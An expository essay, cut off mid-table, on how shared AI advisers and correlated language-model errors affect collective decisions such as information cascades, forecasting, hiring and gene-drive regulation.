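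People do not reason as perfectly as the model assumes. Lu and colleagues fitted their model to an earlier experiment with 480 sequences of eleven participants. The AI was right about 75% of the time and participants' own impressions about 51.5%, so a perfect reasoner would have given the AI eighteen times the weight of an impression. On average, participants gave it only half the weight of an impression. But one AI prediction still counted for as much as 3.5 earlier participants' judgments, or 6.1 if participants saw the prediction before forming an impression. A minority trusted the AI more than themselves, which was enough to start a cascade at once. In simulations, trusting a weak AI too much did more harm than trusting a strong one too little, and giving people separate AI predictions helped more reliably than calling in experts when agreement formed slowly.

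*AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) models financial analysts who recommend a stock in turn, each seeing only the earlier recommendations. Some use the same AI signal, and the rest have their own signals. The analysts know that some of them share a signal but can't tell which ones. Shared signals make runs of identical recommendations more common, but analysts who know this give such runs less weight and rely on their own evidence for longer.

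Which effect is stronger depends on the AI's accuracy and how many analysts use it. If the AI is less accurate than an analyst's own signal, its answer never becomes public. When indifferent analysts choose at random, a wrong cascade is less likely than without AI if a small share of analysts use it, but more likely if more than half do.

A highly accurate AI eventually reveals its answer, because a user will break a run of earlier choices that contradicts it. The crowd then follows the AI and is wrong as often as the AI is. If analysts are right 70% of the time, this happens once the AI's accuracy exceeds 84.5%. The crowd is then wrong less than 15.5% of the time, which is at least as good as it would have done without AI, but the analysts' own signals no longer affect the outcome. Between 70% and 84.5%, a more accurate AI can make the crowd less accurate. In Wang's example, where a tenth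 of analysts use the AI, the chance of a wrong cascade jumps by about three percentage points at one level of AI accuracy and four at another, and the AI must become another four or five points more accurate to undo each jump.

An AI system can also learn from agreement that it helped to create. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each receive one independent clue and then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their contacts. An AI system trains on these beliefs, and people mix its output into their next beliefs. Everyone eventually agrees, and the paper examines how close the consensus comes to the average of the original clues.

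If the system updates quickly, it learns from beliefs that already give too much weight to whichever group talks mostly to itself, and passes them back to everyone. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that essentially no choice of training weights then improves learning in every plausible society, but that such choices exist when updating is slower. A fast system might still help a society whose structure its designers knew. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that separate systems, each trained on the people who know a given topic, improve learning, and that replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. The model includes no new evidence, so it describes how well a society keeps what its members knew at the start.

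### When actors want to match one another

Sharing information can do harm even if everybody knows exactly how reliable it is. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, examine people who want both to act correctly and to act as others do. Ministers setting limits on gene-drive research might be in this position, since each wants a limit suited to the real risk but would prefer not to differ from other countries.

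Each person sees a public signal y, which everyone else also sees, and a private signal x. Write α for the precision of the public signal (1 divided by the variance of its error), β for the precision of each private signal, and r for the weight people place on matching others. The best action for each person is

(1 − r) × (expected truth) + r × (expected average action).

If matching didn't matter, people would give the two signals weights in proportion to α and β. But the public signal is also a guide to what others will do, because they have all seen it. Suppose everyone gives the private signal a weight of k. A person's estimate of the truth gives x a weight of β/(α + β), and the estimate of others' average action gives it k times as much. Consistency requires

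k = (β/(α + β)) × (1 − r + rk), so k = β(1 − r)/(α + β(1 − r)).

The private signal therefore counts as if its precision were only (1 − r) times its true value. Morris and Shin measure welfare by how close actions are to the truth, since in their model one person's gain from matching others is another's loss. The average squared error is

(α + β(1 − r)²) / (α + β(1 − r))².

The table applies this to r = 0.75. Each minister's own experts have a precision of 1, and the public signal is a published AI assessment.

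| Precision of the AI assessment | Weight ministers give it | Weight that minimizes error | Average squared error | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no assessment) | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 33% | 11% | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 33% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 94% | 80% | 0.22 | 0.20 |

An assessment with an eighth of the experts' precision makes ministers' decisions worse than no assessment, even though it contains real information and the ministers are rational.

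Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, argues that such cases are rare. A small increase in public precision lowers welfare only if α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r). The right-hand side is positive only if people care more about matching than about being correct, and it never exceeds 1/8, so the public signal's error variance must be more than eight times that of one person's private information. Svensson thinks this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on forecasting than any private firm does. In his analysis, having a public signal is better than having none if α exceeds (2r − 1)β, so a public signal as precise as a private one always helps.

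Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) reply in *Social value of public information*, where they treat the disagreement as one about the size of the effect and discuss a case in which public and private signals are correlated. Svensson answers that disclosure still helps in that case at the parameter values he considers sensible. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, side with Morris and Shin. They point out that a central bank also influences the economy directly through policy, and find that accounting for this considerably strengthens the case against disclosure.

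On Svensson's argument, governments should welcome a shared AI adviser that is about as accurate as their own experts. But the model's measure of welfare averages the ministers' separate errors, regardless of whether they all point the same way. Suppose the outcome depends on the average of five ministers' limits, perhaps because researchers can move between countries. Without the AI assessment, that average has a squared error of 0.2, because independent errors partly cancel. With an assessment as precise as each minister's experts, and the weights in the table, the squared error rises to 0.65, even though each minister's own limit is more accurate than before.

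The case for public information is stronger if matching others' actions has real benefits, for example when countries need a common standard to enforce a treaty. Svensson cites several extensions of the model in which more public information raises welfare, including one for economies with increasing returns. But Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, find that whenever people gain by aligning their actions, they respond more strongly to public information, and the economy as a whole becomes more volatile.

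### Options that nobody tries again

Groups also learn by trying things, and a shared adviser affects what they try. Hedden and Raghavan reject most objections to monoculture but consider this perhaps the strongest. If the first few recruiters on a hiring platform scroll past a good candidate, the platform may stop showing that candidate to anyone, and nobody will discover the mistake.

They study the problem with a multi-armed bandit, a standard model in which people repeatedly choose among options with unknown success rates and see the result only for the option they choose. Their version has two options, and everyone starts with the results of the same few trials of each. People then arrive one at a time and choose greedily, which means they take whichever option has the better record so far and never experiment to learn more. Under monoculture, each person sees every earlier result. Under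 polyculture, people are split into k groups, and each person sees only the starting trials and their own group's results. Society succeeds if an observer who pools all the results at the end would identify the better option.

Greedy choice can fail quickly. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives the classic example, in which people start with one trial of each option. If the better option fails and the worse one succeeds, the better option's record stays at 0% and the worse one's stays above 0%, so nobody tries the better option again. If the true success rates are 70% and 50%, this happens at the outset in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of cases.

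Hedden and Raghavan's theorem states that, over a long enough period, monoculture fails to identify the better option more often than polyculture does. The proof has three main steps:

1. A greedy sequence eventually settles on one option for good. Let w be the probability, given the starting trials, that it settles on the worse one.
2. Under monoculture there is only one sequence, so society fails with probability w.
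3. Under polyculture, if some groups settle on each option, the observer eventually has unlimited results for both and ranks them correctly. The observer also succeeds if every group settles on the better option. Society therefore fails only if all k groups settle on the worse one, which has probability wᵏ.

If w is 20%, five groups all fail together only 0.03% of the time. In simulations with 1,000 people and randomly drawn success rates, having more groups lowered the failure rate.

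The theorem has two limits that matter for governments. First, the groups share their starting trials, so in the example with one trial each, all the groups ignore the better option in the same 15% of cases, however many groups there are. Second, success means only that the pooled results favor the better option. A group that has settled on the worse one keeps using it unless someone collects the results and shares them with the group.

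Hedden and Raghavan add the qualification that Google, Netflix and similar platforms do experiment, by showing some results they expect to be worse. They also note that people with varied preferences, or who sometimes ignore recommendations, generate information without intending to. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) find in *Bandit Social Learning* that pessimistic people fail about as often as unbiased ones, but Hedden and Raghavan cite the same paper for the result that a small share of risk-seekers can explore enough for everyone.

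Hiring also forces some exploration, because firms can't all employ the same person. To test whether this is enough, Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 100 candidates over 200 rounds. All firms saw every result, and each started with five trials of each candidate. These were the same five for every firm under monoculture and a different five for each firm under polyculture. Polyculture led to better hires and a more accurate final list of the best candidates for every number of firms they tried. Some of that advantage must come from having more starting trials in total. When they gave every firm all the starting trials pooled into one ensemble, firms hired much better people than under polyculture, and the final list was about equally accurate.

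The ensemble's success in this simulation doesn't carry over to the simpler two-option model. In the simulation, firms with pooled evidence still have to move down the list and hire different people, so they keep learning about many candidates. In the two-option model, everyone can take the same option, and pooling the results causes the failure. A shared adviser there would have to deliberately recommend experiments. The Upper Confidence Bound algorithm does this by ranking options by how good they might plausibly be, which favours those with the least evidence. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that users would accept such an adviser, since nobody wants to buy a car that is probably worse in order to inform later buyers.

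### Learning about acts that cannot be undone

A bandit model assumes that people survive a bad result and can choose differently next time. If releasing the mosquitoes would ruin ecosystems everywhere, no group can try it and report back. Dividing people into separate groups then raises the risk, because a single group that misjudges the danger could release them (the unilateralist's curse). An algorithm that favours uncertain options would raise the risk further.

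The theorem does apply to smaller, reversible steps, such as laboratory studies, trials in sealed cages, or releases of mosquitoes that can't reproduce. As with the choice of hazards to investigate, separate advisers make it more likely that some government runs a trial the others neglect. But a reversible trial may not show how an organism behaves once it spreads, in which case more trials of the same kind would not help.

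Shared advice can also end research on cautious alternatives. Suppose the first field trial of a safer mosquito, whose altered gene dies out after a few generations, goes badly by chance. If an adviser would abandon a good alternative after such a trial 30% of the time, a shared adviser would end research on it in all five countries 30% of the time. Five independent advisers would all abandon it 0.24% of the time. If all five countries abandoned the safer mosquito, the riskier one might look like the only option left, even though nobody had learned anything new about the riskier one.

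Governments could get most of the benefit by choosing their trials separately and pooling the results before any irreversible decision. The timing matters because, in the two-option model, greedy groups that see all of one another's results from the start behave like one group. Even with pooling, if governments refuse a release, they never find out what it would have done, so an adviser's mistaken warning against a safe organism can go uncorrected indefinitely. If the adviser wrongly approves a dangerous organism, the error may be corrected only after the damage is permanent.

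## How often AI models make the same mistakes

Five governments with five different AI advisers might have nearly five independent opinions or barely more than one, depending on how much the advisers' errors overlap. The calculations so far have assumed a value for that overlap. Researchers can now estimate it for language models, because developers and universities test hundreds of models on the same questions and publish the results for each question. The 2022 tests of shared components did not compare different models on the same question.

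### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The other, from Stanford's Helm project, covers 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. For every pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option.

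If models picked among the wrong options at random, two models that both got a question wrong would give the same answer 33% of the time on Helm and 12.7% on Hugging Face. The actual averages were 60% and 42%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than they would by chance.

A few pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. When two of Meta's Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which is unsurprising because they are closely related. But a Google model (text-unicorn) and one from the company Writer (palmyra-x-v3) were both wrong on about 22% of all questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. A customer who bought both for a second opinion would have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

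In a third test, 20 models from five companies rated how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of these combinations by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. They then used regression to estimate what makes a pair of models more alike in each test.

| | Hugging Face (same wrong answer) | Helm (same wrong answer) | Résumés (correlation of errors) |
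|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pair from different companies | 40% | 60% | 0.65 |
| Added if both come from one company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points | 0.02 (may be zero) |
| Added if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | no data | no data |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points | 0.09 |

On Helm, being accurate increased the similarity of two models' errors about six times as much as coming from the same company did. Governments that each chose one of the best available models would therefore tend to choose models that make the same mistakes, even if the models came from different companies.

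The résumé figure is the closest to the ρ of the earlier sections, because it compares errors in numerical estimates. Five advisers whose errors had a correlation of 0.65 would be worth about 1.4 independent advisers. But the method probably overstates the correlation, because any mistake in the human rating counts as an error by every model. If two models and the human rater all made independent errors of the same size, the models' measured errors would still have a correlation of 0.5.

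Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with these ratings. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of the applicants on its list. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though every firm may have been right to reject some of them.

In a second simulation, each firm hired one person. Among the groups using language models, firms that all used the same randomly chosen model hired the weakest people. Firms that used recent models from five companies got the best results, although these models' errors overlapped more than those of models chosen at random. Using different models helped, but not enough to justify choosing worse ones.

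The recent models in that simulation, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, date from 2024. Developers have released several generations since, so the percentages don't show whether newer models have grown more alike.

### Correcting for accuracy

The rate at which two models agree when both are wrong doesn't measure how often they are wrong together. This omission matters most for yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), a measure that covers both kinds of overlap.

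Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each. Each model gets 20 wrong. They are both wrong on 12 of the same questions, and on 8 of those they choose the same wrong option. The measure then takes three steps:

1. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of questions on which they give the same answer. They are both right on 72 and make the same mistake on 8, so c_obs is 80%.
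2. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models with the same accuracy would show. Both would be right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, and both would choose the same wrong option 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 1.3% of the time, so c_exp is 65.3%.
3. CAPA is the excess agreement as a share of the largest possible excess:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp) = (0.800 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42.

A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. When a model gives a probability for each option, the calculation uses those probabilities instead of the top choice. If one model gives an option 51% and another gives it 49%, they count as similar even if their top choices differ.

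On yes-or-no questions, all 12 joint mistakes in the example would be identical, and κ would be 0.5. For two equally accurate models, κ on such questions is the ordinary correlation between their mistaken verdicts. In the bell-curve model used earlier, a verdict correlation of 0.5 at this error rate corresponds to a ρ of about 0.75.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face collection. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and models with an unusual architecture called Mamba seemed to follow it too.

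Shared mistakes also weaken the common safeguard of having one AI model judge another's work. A judge that would make the same mistake will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues had nine models grade 39 other models' written answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model was less accurate on multiple-choice questions (41% against 51%). Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A second AI system reviewing a safety assessment is therefore most useful if it makes mistakes on different questions from the first, and choosing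 a different brand does not guarantee this.

### Hard questions and the choice of baseline

Every figure for excess agreement depends on a null model, a baseline for how much independent models would agree. Kim and colleagues assumed that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, while Goel and colleagues used the models' average accuracy. Jo and two coauthors, including Garg, who had also worked on the Kim study, showed that a slightly more detailed baseline can remove most of the excess.

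The example above shows how this can happen. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions are hard and 80 are easy. Each model independently gets wrong 80% of the hard questions and 5% of the easy ones, which makes 16 + 4 = 20 mistakes, as before. On average, both models are wrong on 20 × 0.8² = 12.8 hard questions and 80 × 0.05² = 0.2 easy ones, or 13 in all.

Suppose also that every question has one tempting wrong option. A mistaken model picks it 80% of the time and each of the other two wrong options 10% of the time. Two mistaken models then choose the same option 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time.

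| | Observed | Expected from accuracy alone | Expected if 20 questions are hard and wrong options vary in appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| Both choose the same wrong option | 8 | 1.3 | 8.6 |
| Same option, as a share of joint mistakes | 67% | 33% | 66% |

The two models are wrong together three times as often as independent models with the same accuracy would be. When the baseline also accounts for difficulty, they are wrong together slightly less often than expected.

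Difficulty can also make models look more alike as they improve. Suppose a fifth of the questions on a test are hard, and two models each get 30% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones wrong. If their mistakes on any given question are independent, the correlation between their mistakes across the test is 0.17. If both improve until they get only 5% of the easy questions wrong, the correlation rises to 0.56, even though their mistakes on any given question are still independent. Errors in the answer key have the same effect, because good models will all be marked wrong on the same questions.

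To estimate difficulty from real data, Jo used item response theory, a method from psychological testing. The chance that model j gets item i right is

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where θ is the model's ability, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and d is higher for easier items. With a = 1, a model of ability 1 has an 84% chance of getting an item with d = 0 right, but only a 16% chance if d = −2. Jo treated each answer option as a separate item, so that the method could also account for tempting wrong options. The difference between what a model did and what the formula predicts is its residual, and any correlation between two models' residuals is agreement that the baseline hasn't explained.

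Jo applied this to the Helm collection and to a larger set of 451 models from Hugging Face. When every item had the same difficulty, the residuals were strongly correlated, slightly more than under the two earlier baselines. When difficulty varied, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

This does not establish that the models are independent, because the method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If the only models in a study were five copies of one system, all five would get each question right or all five would get it wrong. The method would classify every question as very easy or very hard and attribute all the agreement to difficulty, even though the models are identical.

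Monoculture is hardest to measure when nearly all the available models are part of it. When Jo analysed only OpenAI's models from the Helm collection, which probably have much in common, their residuals showed no clear correlation. The OpenAI models began to look alike as the researchers added models from other companies. The same thing happened in a controlled test with 40 random forests, a standard type of prediction model, which looked unrelated until the researchers added models of other types.

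A detailed enough baseline can account for any overlap in models' mistakes. With two models, an analyst could sort the questions by whether both models were right, only the first was, only the second was, or neither was. Within each of these four groups, both results are certain, so no correlation remains. Jo proves that the same can be done for any number of models.

To interpret the Helm and Hugging Face results, Jo allowed models to differ in two kinds of ability instead of one. On Helm, the models still differed almost entirely in overall accuracy, so the data can't distinguish independent models from models that share the same weaknesses. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters. These seemed to reflect who had built the models and from what, and did not correspond to strength in particular subjects. Jo regards this as evidence of some real monoculture, because the term is meant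 to capture shared origins.

The figures of 60% and 42% are still correct as rates of matching mistakes, but the gap between them and random choice no longer shows that shared training caused the matches. Kim and colleagues had acknowledged that some questions are harder than others and that some wrong answers are closer to the truth. The trend towards similarity among more accurate models is also less certain, since question difficulty can produce it.

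Goel and colleagues had already considered this explanation and rejected it because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. But their measure assumes all wrong options are equally likely, so tempting wrong options could still account for part of the overlap. Jo did not test newer models, so this dispute also concerns older systems.

The choice of baseline matters when a government considers whether some other adviser would do better, though it does not change how many mistakes two advisers share. A question that is hard for every language model in a study may be easy for a toxicologist, and a study of language models alone would not reveal this. Jo advises analysts to choose a varied set of models and questions, to decide on theoretical grounds which kinds of agreement to treat as normal, and to report whether the results hold under a different baseline.

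### Games and markets

Models can also give the same answer when no answer is wrong. In Ballestero and colleagues' guessing games, copies of a model still matched 27% of the time when told to differ, against 4% for people. The instructions promised a reward for differing, but the models received no payment. The copies matched less than half as often as they did without that instruction, so *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) overstates the result when it describes models as staying alike even when payoffs reward divergence. But pairs of models that matched often without an incentive also tended to match more often when they were trying to differ.

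Telling the models to differ from the other player changed their written reasoning more than their answers. Ballestero and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasoning. When the goal was to differ, the share of texts that mentioned choosing something obscure, or something the other player would not expect, was 68 percentage points higher, but the matching rate was only 31 points lower.

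Telling models to list up to 100 valid answers and choose one at random worked better than reasoning, with copies matching 12% of the time. When only one of the two players did this and the other tried to differ, they matched 4% of the time, probably because they were no longer following the same procedure. Raising the models' temperature, which makes their output more random, had no statistically clear effect. Giving the models human personas with different ages and occupations made them somewhat more like people, but people still did much better.

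These games last one round, and players who make the same choice face no pressure to choose differently afterwards. Ezaki and colleagues simulated a freight market that does create such pressure. Fifty AI agents, acting for companies with goods to ship, each ranked three of twenty trucking firms every day for thirty days. If a firm was full, the load went to the agent's next choice. Firms raised their prices when they had more requests than they could handle, and customer ratings built up over time. The agents ran on small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that were newer than those in the other studies.

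On the first day, the three most popular firms received an average of 79% of first choices. Models from all three AI companies had the same favourite. In the market the paper describes in most detail, that favourite was the cheapest of the highly reliable firms, so a sensible human buyer might well have picked it too. As with hard exam questions, some of the agreement comes from what the models were shown, so not all of it should be counted as shared error.

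The concentration then declined. In one run, the favourite's price reached its upper limit within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Agents turned to cheap firms with few or no ratings, and those firms then gained ratings. By the end of the month, the top three firms had about 46% of first choices in a typical market, compared with about 18% if the agents had chosen at random. The adjustment raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 and halved shippers' gains from trade. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices respond more slowly, the favourite lost its position more slowly but ended up with about the same share, which suggests that the limits on capacity caused most of the decline.

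Changing the rules reduced concentration more than mixing the models did. Dividing the agents among the three companies' models reduced the top firms' final share to 41%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in five runs. Showing each firm's remaining capacity reduced it to 29% and doubled the shippers' gains. The effect of the list's length depended on the model. With OpenAI's model, concentration stayed low when each agent saw ten firms or fewer and rose sharply when each saw fifteen, while with Anthropic's model it stayed low at every length.

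All fifty agents had the same instructions except for their priorities, so Ezaki and colleagues regard the first-day agreement as a worst case. Real companies would write their own instructions and connect their agents to different tools. The trucking firms also raised and lowered prices by a fixed formula, and a firm's reliability had no effect on whether goods arrived.

The closest parallel in safety work is choosing which hazards to investigate. A public register of hazards that laboratories are already studying would do what the display of remaining capacity did, and might spread out the work even if every laboratory used the same AI system. Nothing similar would correct a decision to release an organism. The organism does not become unavailable or more expensive when too many governments approve it, and if one approval is enough for release, their initial agreement decides the outcome.

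### Judgments with no answer key

The examinations differ more basically from judgments about an unprecedented danger because their answers are already known. Researchers can count shared mistakes only if they know which answers are wrong. The first step of CAPA only compares two models' answers, so it doesn't need an answer key, but the correction for accuracy does. For a new kind of organism, researchers could measure how often advisers agree, but not whether they agree because they are right.

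Multiple-choice questions also list the possible answers, whereas an adviser assessing a gene drive has to think of the ways it might go wrong, and two advisers could both overlook the same one. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues tested this kind of mistake, and both call for work on free-form answers. Jo notes that it is unclear what baseline would suit such answers.

Models' mistakes could overlap more or less on unprecedented dangers than they did in the tests. Cohen and colleagues showed that more data makes it less likely that models will all miss a rare type of case. But a danger that has never occurred is absent from every dataset, so models from different companies could all miss it. However, Armstrong expects people to disagree most about small chances of extreme harm, because they have to rely on theory. Language models might disagree for the same reason, though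 they may also have learned the same theories from the same publications.

Researchers could ask models to assess dangers that experts of the time missed, such as the release of rabbits in Australia, but this test is imperfect because the models were trained on accounts of what happened. Forecasting questions, such as those on the website Metaculus, avoid this problem if nobody knows the outcome when the models answer. They are useful for measuring shared errors because most are settled within months or years, whereas a mistaken belief that a new technology is safe may go unrecognized until it causes harm.

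## Whether leaders and institutions inherit the errors of the AI they consult

Errors that AI models share do harm only if people follow the models' advice. If five governments consulted five AI systems with the same blind spot, but each trusted its own toxicologists instead, the blind spot would not affect their decisions. Researchers have studied how far forecasters, medical trainees and online volunteers follow AI advice, and whether they lose their independent judgment when they do. The results are mixed.

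### Forecasters on Metaculus

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, used forecasting questions to test whether AI models make the same errors and whether human forecasters have picked up those errors. Metaculus combines its users' probabilities into one community forecast, a median that gives recent entries more weight. Spiro collected 568 yes-or-no questions that closed between 2019 and 2025, and in 2025 asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a probability on each. An error is the probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a 70% forecast for something that didn't happen has an error of +0.7.

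The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82. The other two pairs had correlations of 0.75 and 0.74, and the average across all three pairs was 0.77. Spiro estimates that the three models together are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters (the formula for the effective number of opinions gives 1.2). Spiro puts the usual correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3.

The correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence of shared bias than it seems, because every forecaster's error contains the same outcome. Two perfect forecasters who both said 70%, about events that happen 70% of the time, would have identical errors and a correlation of 1. If half the questions end in yes and two people guess independently, with guesses scattered around 50% with a standard deviation of 25 points, their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The human range comes from earlier research on other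 questions, so it isn't directly comparable. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

The human crowd was much more accurate than any of the models. On the Brier score, which is the average squared error, a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25 and a perfect one gets 0. The crowd scored 0.084 and the models between 0.161 and 0.183. The models had probably seen some of the outcomes in their training data, so Spiro repeated the comparison without the 154 questions on which all three were nearly certain and right. On the remaining 414, the crowd scored 0.100 and the models between 0.212 and 0.248. But some of the excluded questions may be ones the models answered well without having seen the outcome, so their real ability probably lies between the two sets of scores.

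To find out whether the models' errors had reached the crowd, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each question, the study compared the last community forecast before November with the first one after 1 February 2023. It then related the change to the eventual outcome and to the models' own forecasts:

change = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − old forecast) + 0.023 × (models' forecast − old forecast)

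Suppose the crowd's forecast was 40%, the models' forecast was 60%, and the event happened. The outcome adds 0.061 × 60 = 3.7 points and the models add 0.023 × 20 = 0.5 points. The constant subtracts 1.5, so the equation predicts that the crowd's forecast would rise by about 2.6 points. The crowd tended to move towards the models' forecasts (the correlation was 0.20), but once the equation controls for the outcome, the models' contribution is too small to distinguish from zero.

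That doesn't rule out an influence. The 95% range for the models' coefficient runs from −0.027 to 0.073, and the top of that range is larger than the coefficient for the truth. If the real effect were as large as the estimate, a study of this size would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it, and Spiro calculates that reliable detection would take about 500 questions. The test also covers only the first two months after ChatGPT's release, and it uses forecasts from 2025 models, which nobody could have consulted at the time.

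Spiro also compared the models' and the crowd's errors by subject. On technology questions that closed before November 2022, both overestimated the chance of yes by 25 points. Across five subjects, their errors had a correlation of 0.87 in the earlier period and −0.28 afterwards, whereas copying would have raised the correlation. The samples are small, with only eight technology questions and six health questions in the later period. Without technology, the earlier correlation would be 0.55, and by Spiro's own significance test the drop could easily be chance.

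Spiro infers that the models learned human biases from human writing, and that the danger is that AI will confirm mistakes people already make. The limited transmission was found in one unusual crowd, Metaculus forecasters, who are skilled and care about their accuracy. A few people copying a chatbot would also hardly move a median. Spiro expects that less expert people, who are more likely to treat AI as an authority, might behave differently.

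### Experiments with a shared adviser

Experiments can isolate the effect of advice by giving it to some people and not to others. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, found that AI advice made people's answers more accurate but also more similar. People lost some of their "unique human knowledge", which is what they know that the AI does not. When the researchers used the experimental data to simulate groups, those with AI advice did far worse than those without it. Personalized advice worked well for both individuals and groups.

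Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) got a less clear result in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. In November 2023 they asked online volunteers to forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea that December. Each of the 991 people in the final sample could chat with one of three AI assistants. One was GPT-4 Turbo, told to follow good forecasting practice. Another was the same model, told to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events happen. The third was a weaker model that gave no forecasts and served as the comparison. The table leaves out one question and gives errors in standard deviations of the comparison group's errors.

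| Assistant | Average error of one person | Error of the group's median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, good practice | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, biased | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Both versions of GPT-4 Turbo helped individuals, but the effect on the group depended on the quality of the advice. With the biased assistant, the average person's error fell by 30% while the error of the group's median nearly doubled. On its own, that assistant overestimated the number of migrants almost sixfold, and taking the median can't remove an error that everyone shares.

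The question left out of the table asked about the computing power behind Bitcoin, which some volunteers may have confused with Bitcoin's price. With that question included, the group with the biased assistant had the best median of the three, apparently because the assistant's inflated numbers were closer to a very large true value. The researchers had not planned to exclude the question. They conclude only that AI advice didn't consistently make the crowd better or worse.

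*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that AI help can make a group's diagnostic errors more varied. In the first of two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital, 336 novices learned to recognize lung cancer on CT scans and then diagnosed 30 scans each. Some had AI help while training, some while diagnosing, some at both stages and some at neither. The researchers then calculated how often committees of three would have reached the right diagnosis by majority vote. The committees never met, so the results reflect only how the members' separate errors overlapped.

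| AI help | One novice right | Committee of three right | Committee, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| While training | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| While diagnosing | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| At both stages | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Without AI, committees scored 5.1 points lower than they would have if their members' errors had been independent. AI help while diagnosing cut this shortfall to 2.3 points, but help only while training widened it slightly, to 6.4. Novices' errors on individual scans show the same pattern. Without AI, when one novice got a scan wrong, about 47 of the other 83 in the group did too, compared with about 27 if errors had been independent. With AI help while diagnosing, about 26 others got it wrong, compared with about 20 if errors had been independent.

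The novices evidently already had similar misconceptions, and the AI corrected many of them. The novices often overruled the AI, so its errors didn't replace theirs. The published figures imply that the AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans, or 83%. On the five it got wrong, novices followed it only about a third of the time. Committees that had AI help at both stages were right more often than the AI, which couldn't have happened if everyone had always followed it.

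The second experiment found that the benefit could last after novices stopped using AI. Novices who had used AI on their first 15 scans diagnosed the next 15 without it, and their committees were right 93.2% of the time, compared with 82.1% for committees of novices who never had AI.

Novices who had AI only while diagnosing raised fewer false alarms than novices without AI, but they found 71% of cancers, compared with 79%. The committee figures count a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. A government reviewing a dangerous organism would consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so AI advice could make its officials more accurate overall but worse at catching real dangers.

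### How often people follow wrong advice

The novices' independence on those five scans may be unusual. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student essay on corporate risk, cites a preprint by Shaw and Nave in which 79.8% of 1,372 participants followed AI recommendations even when they were wrong. According to the essay, wrong advice lowered participants' accuracy by 14 points, but both wrong and right advice raised their confidence.

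Differences of this size have a large effect on collective decisions. Suppose five governments ask the same AI about a dangerous organism, and it wrongly reports that a release would be safe. The table gives the chance that the release goes ahead, assuming each government decides independently whether to follow the advice or overrule it.

| Chance that each follows the wrong advice | One is enough | A majority must agree | All five must agree |
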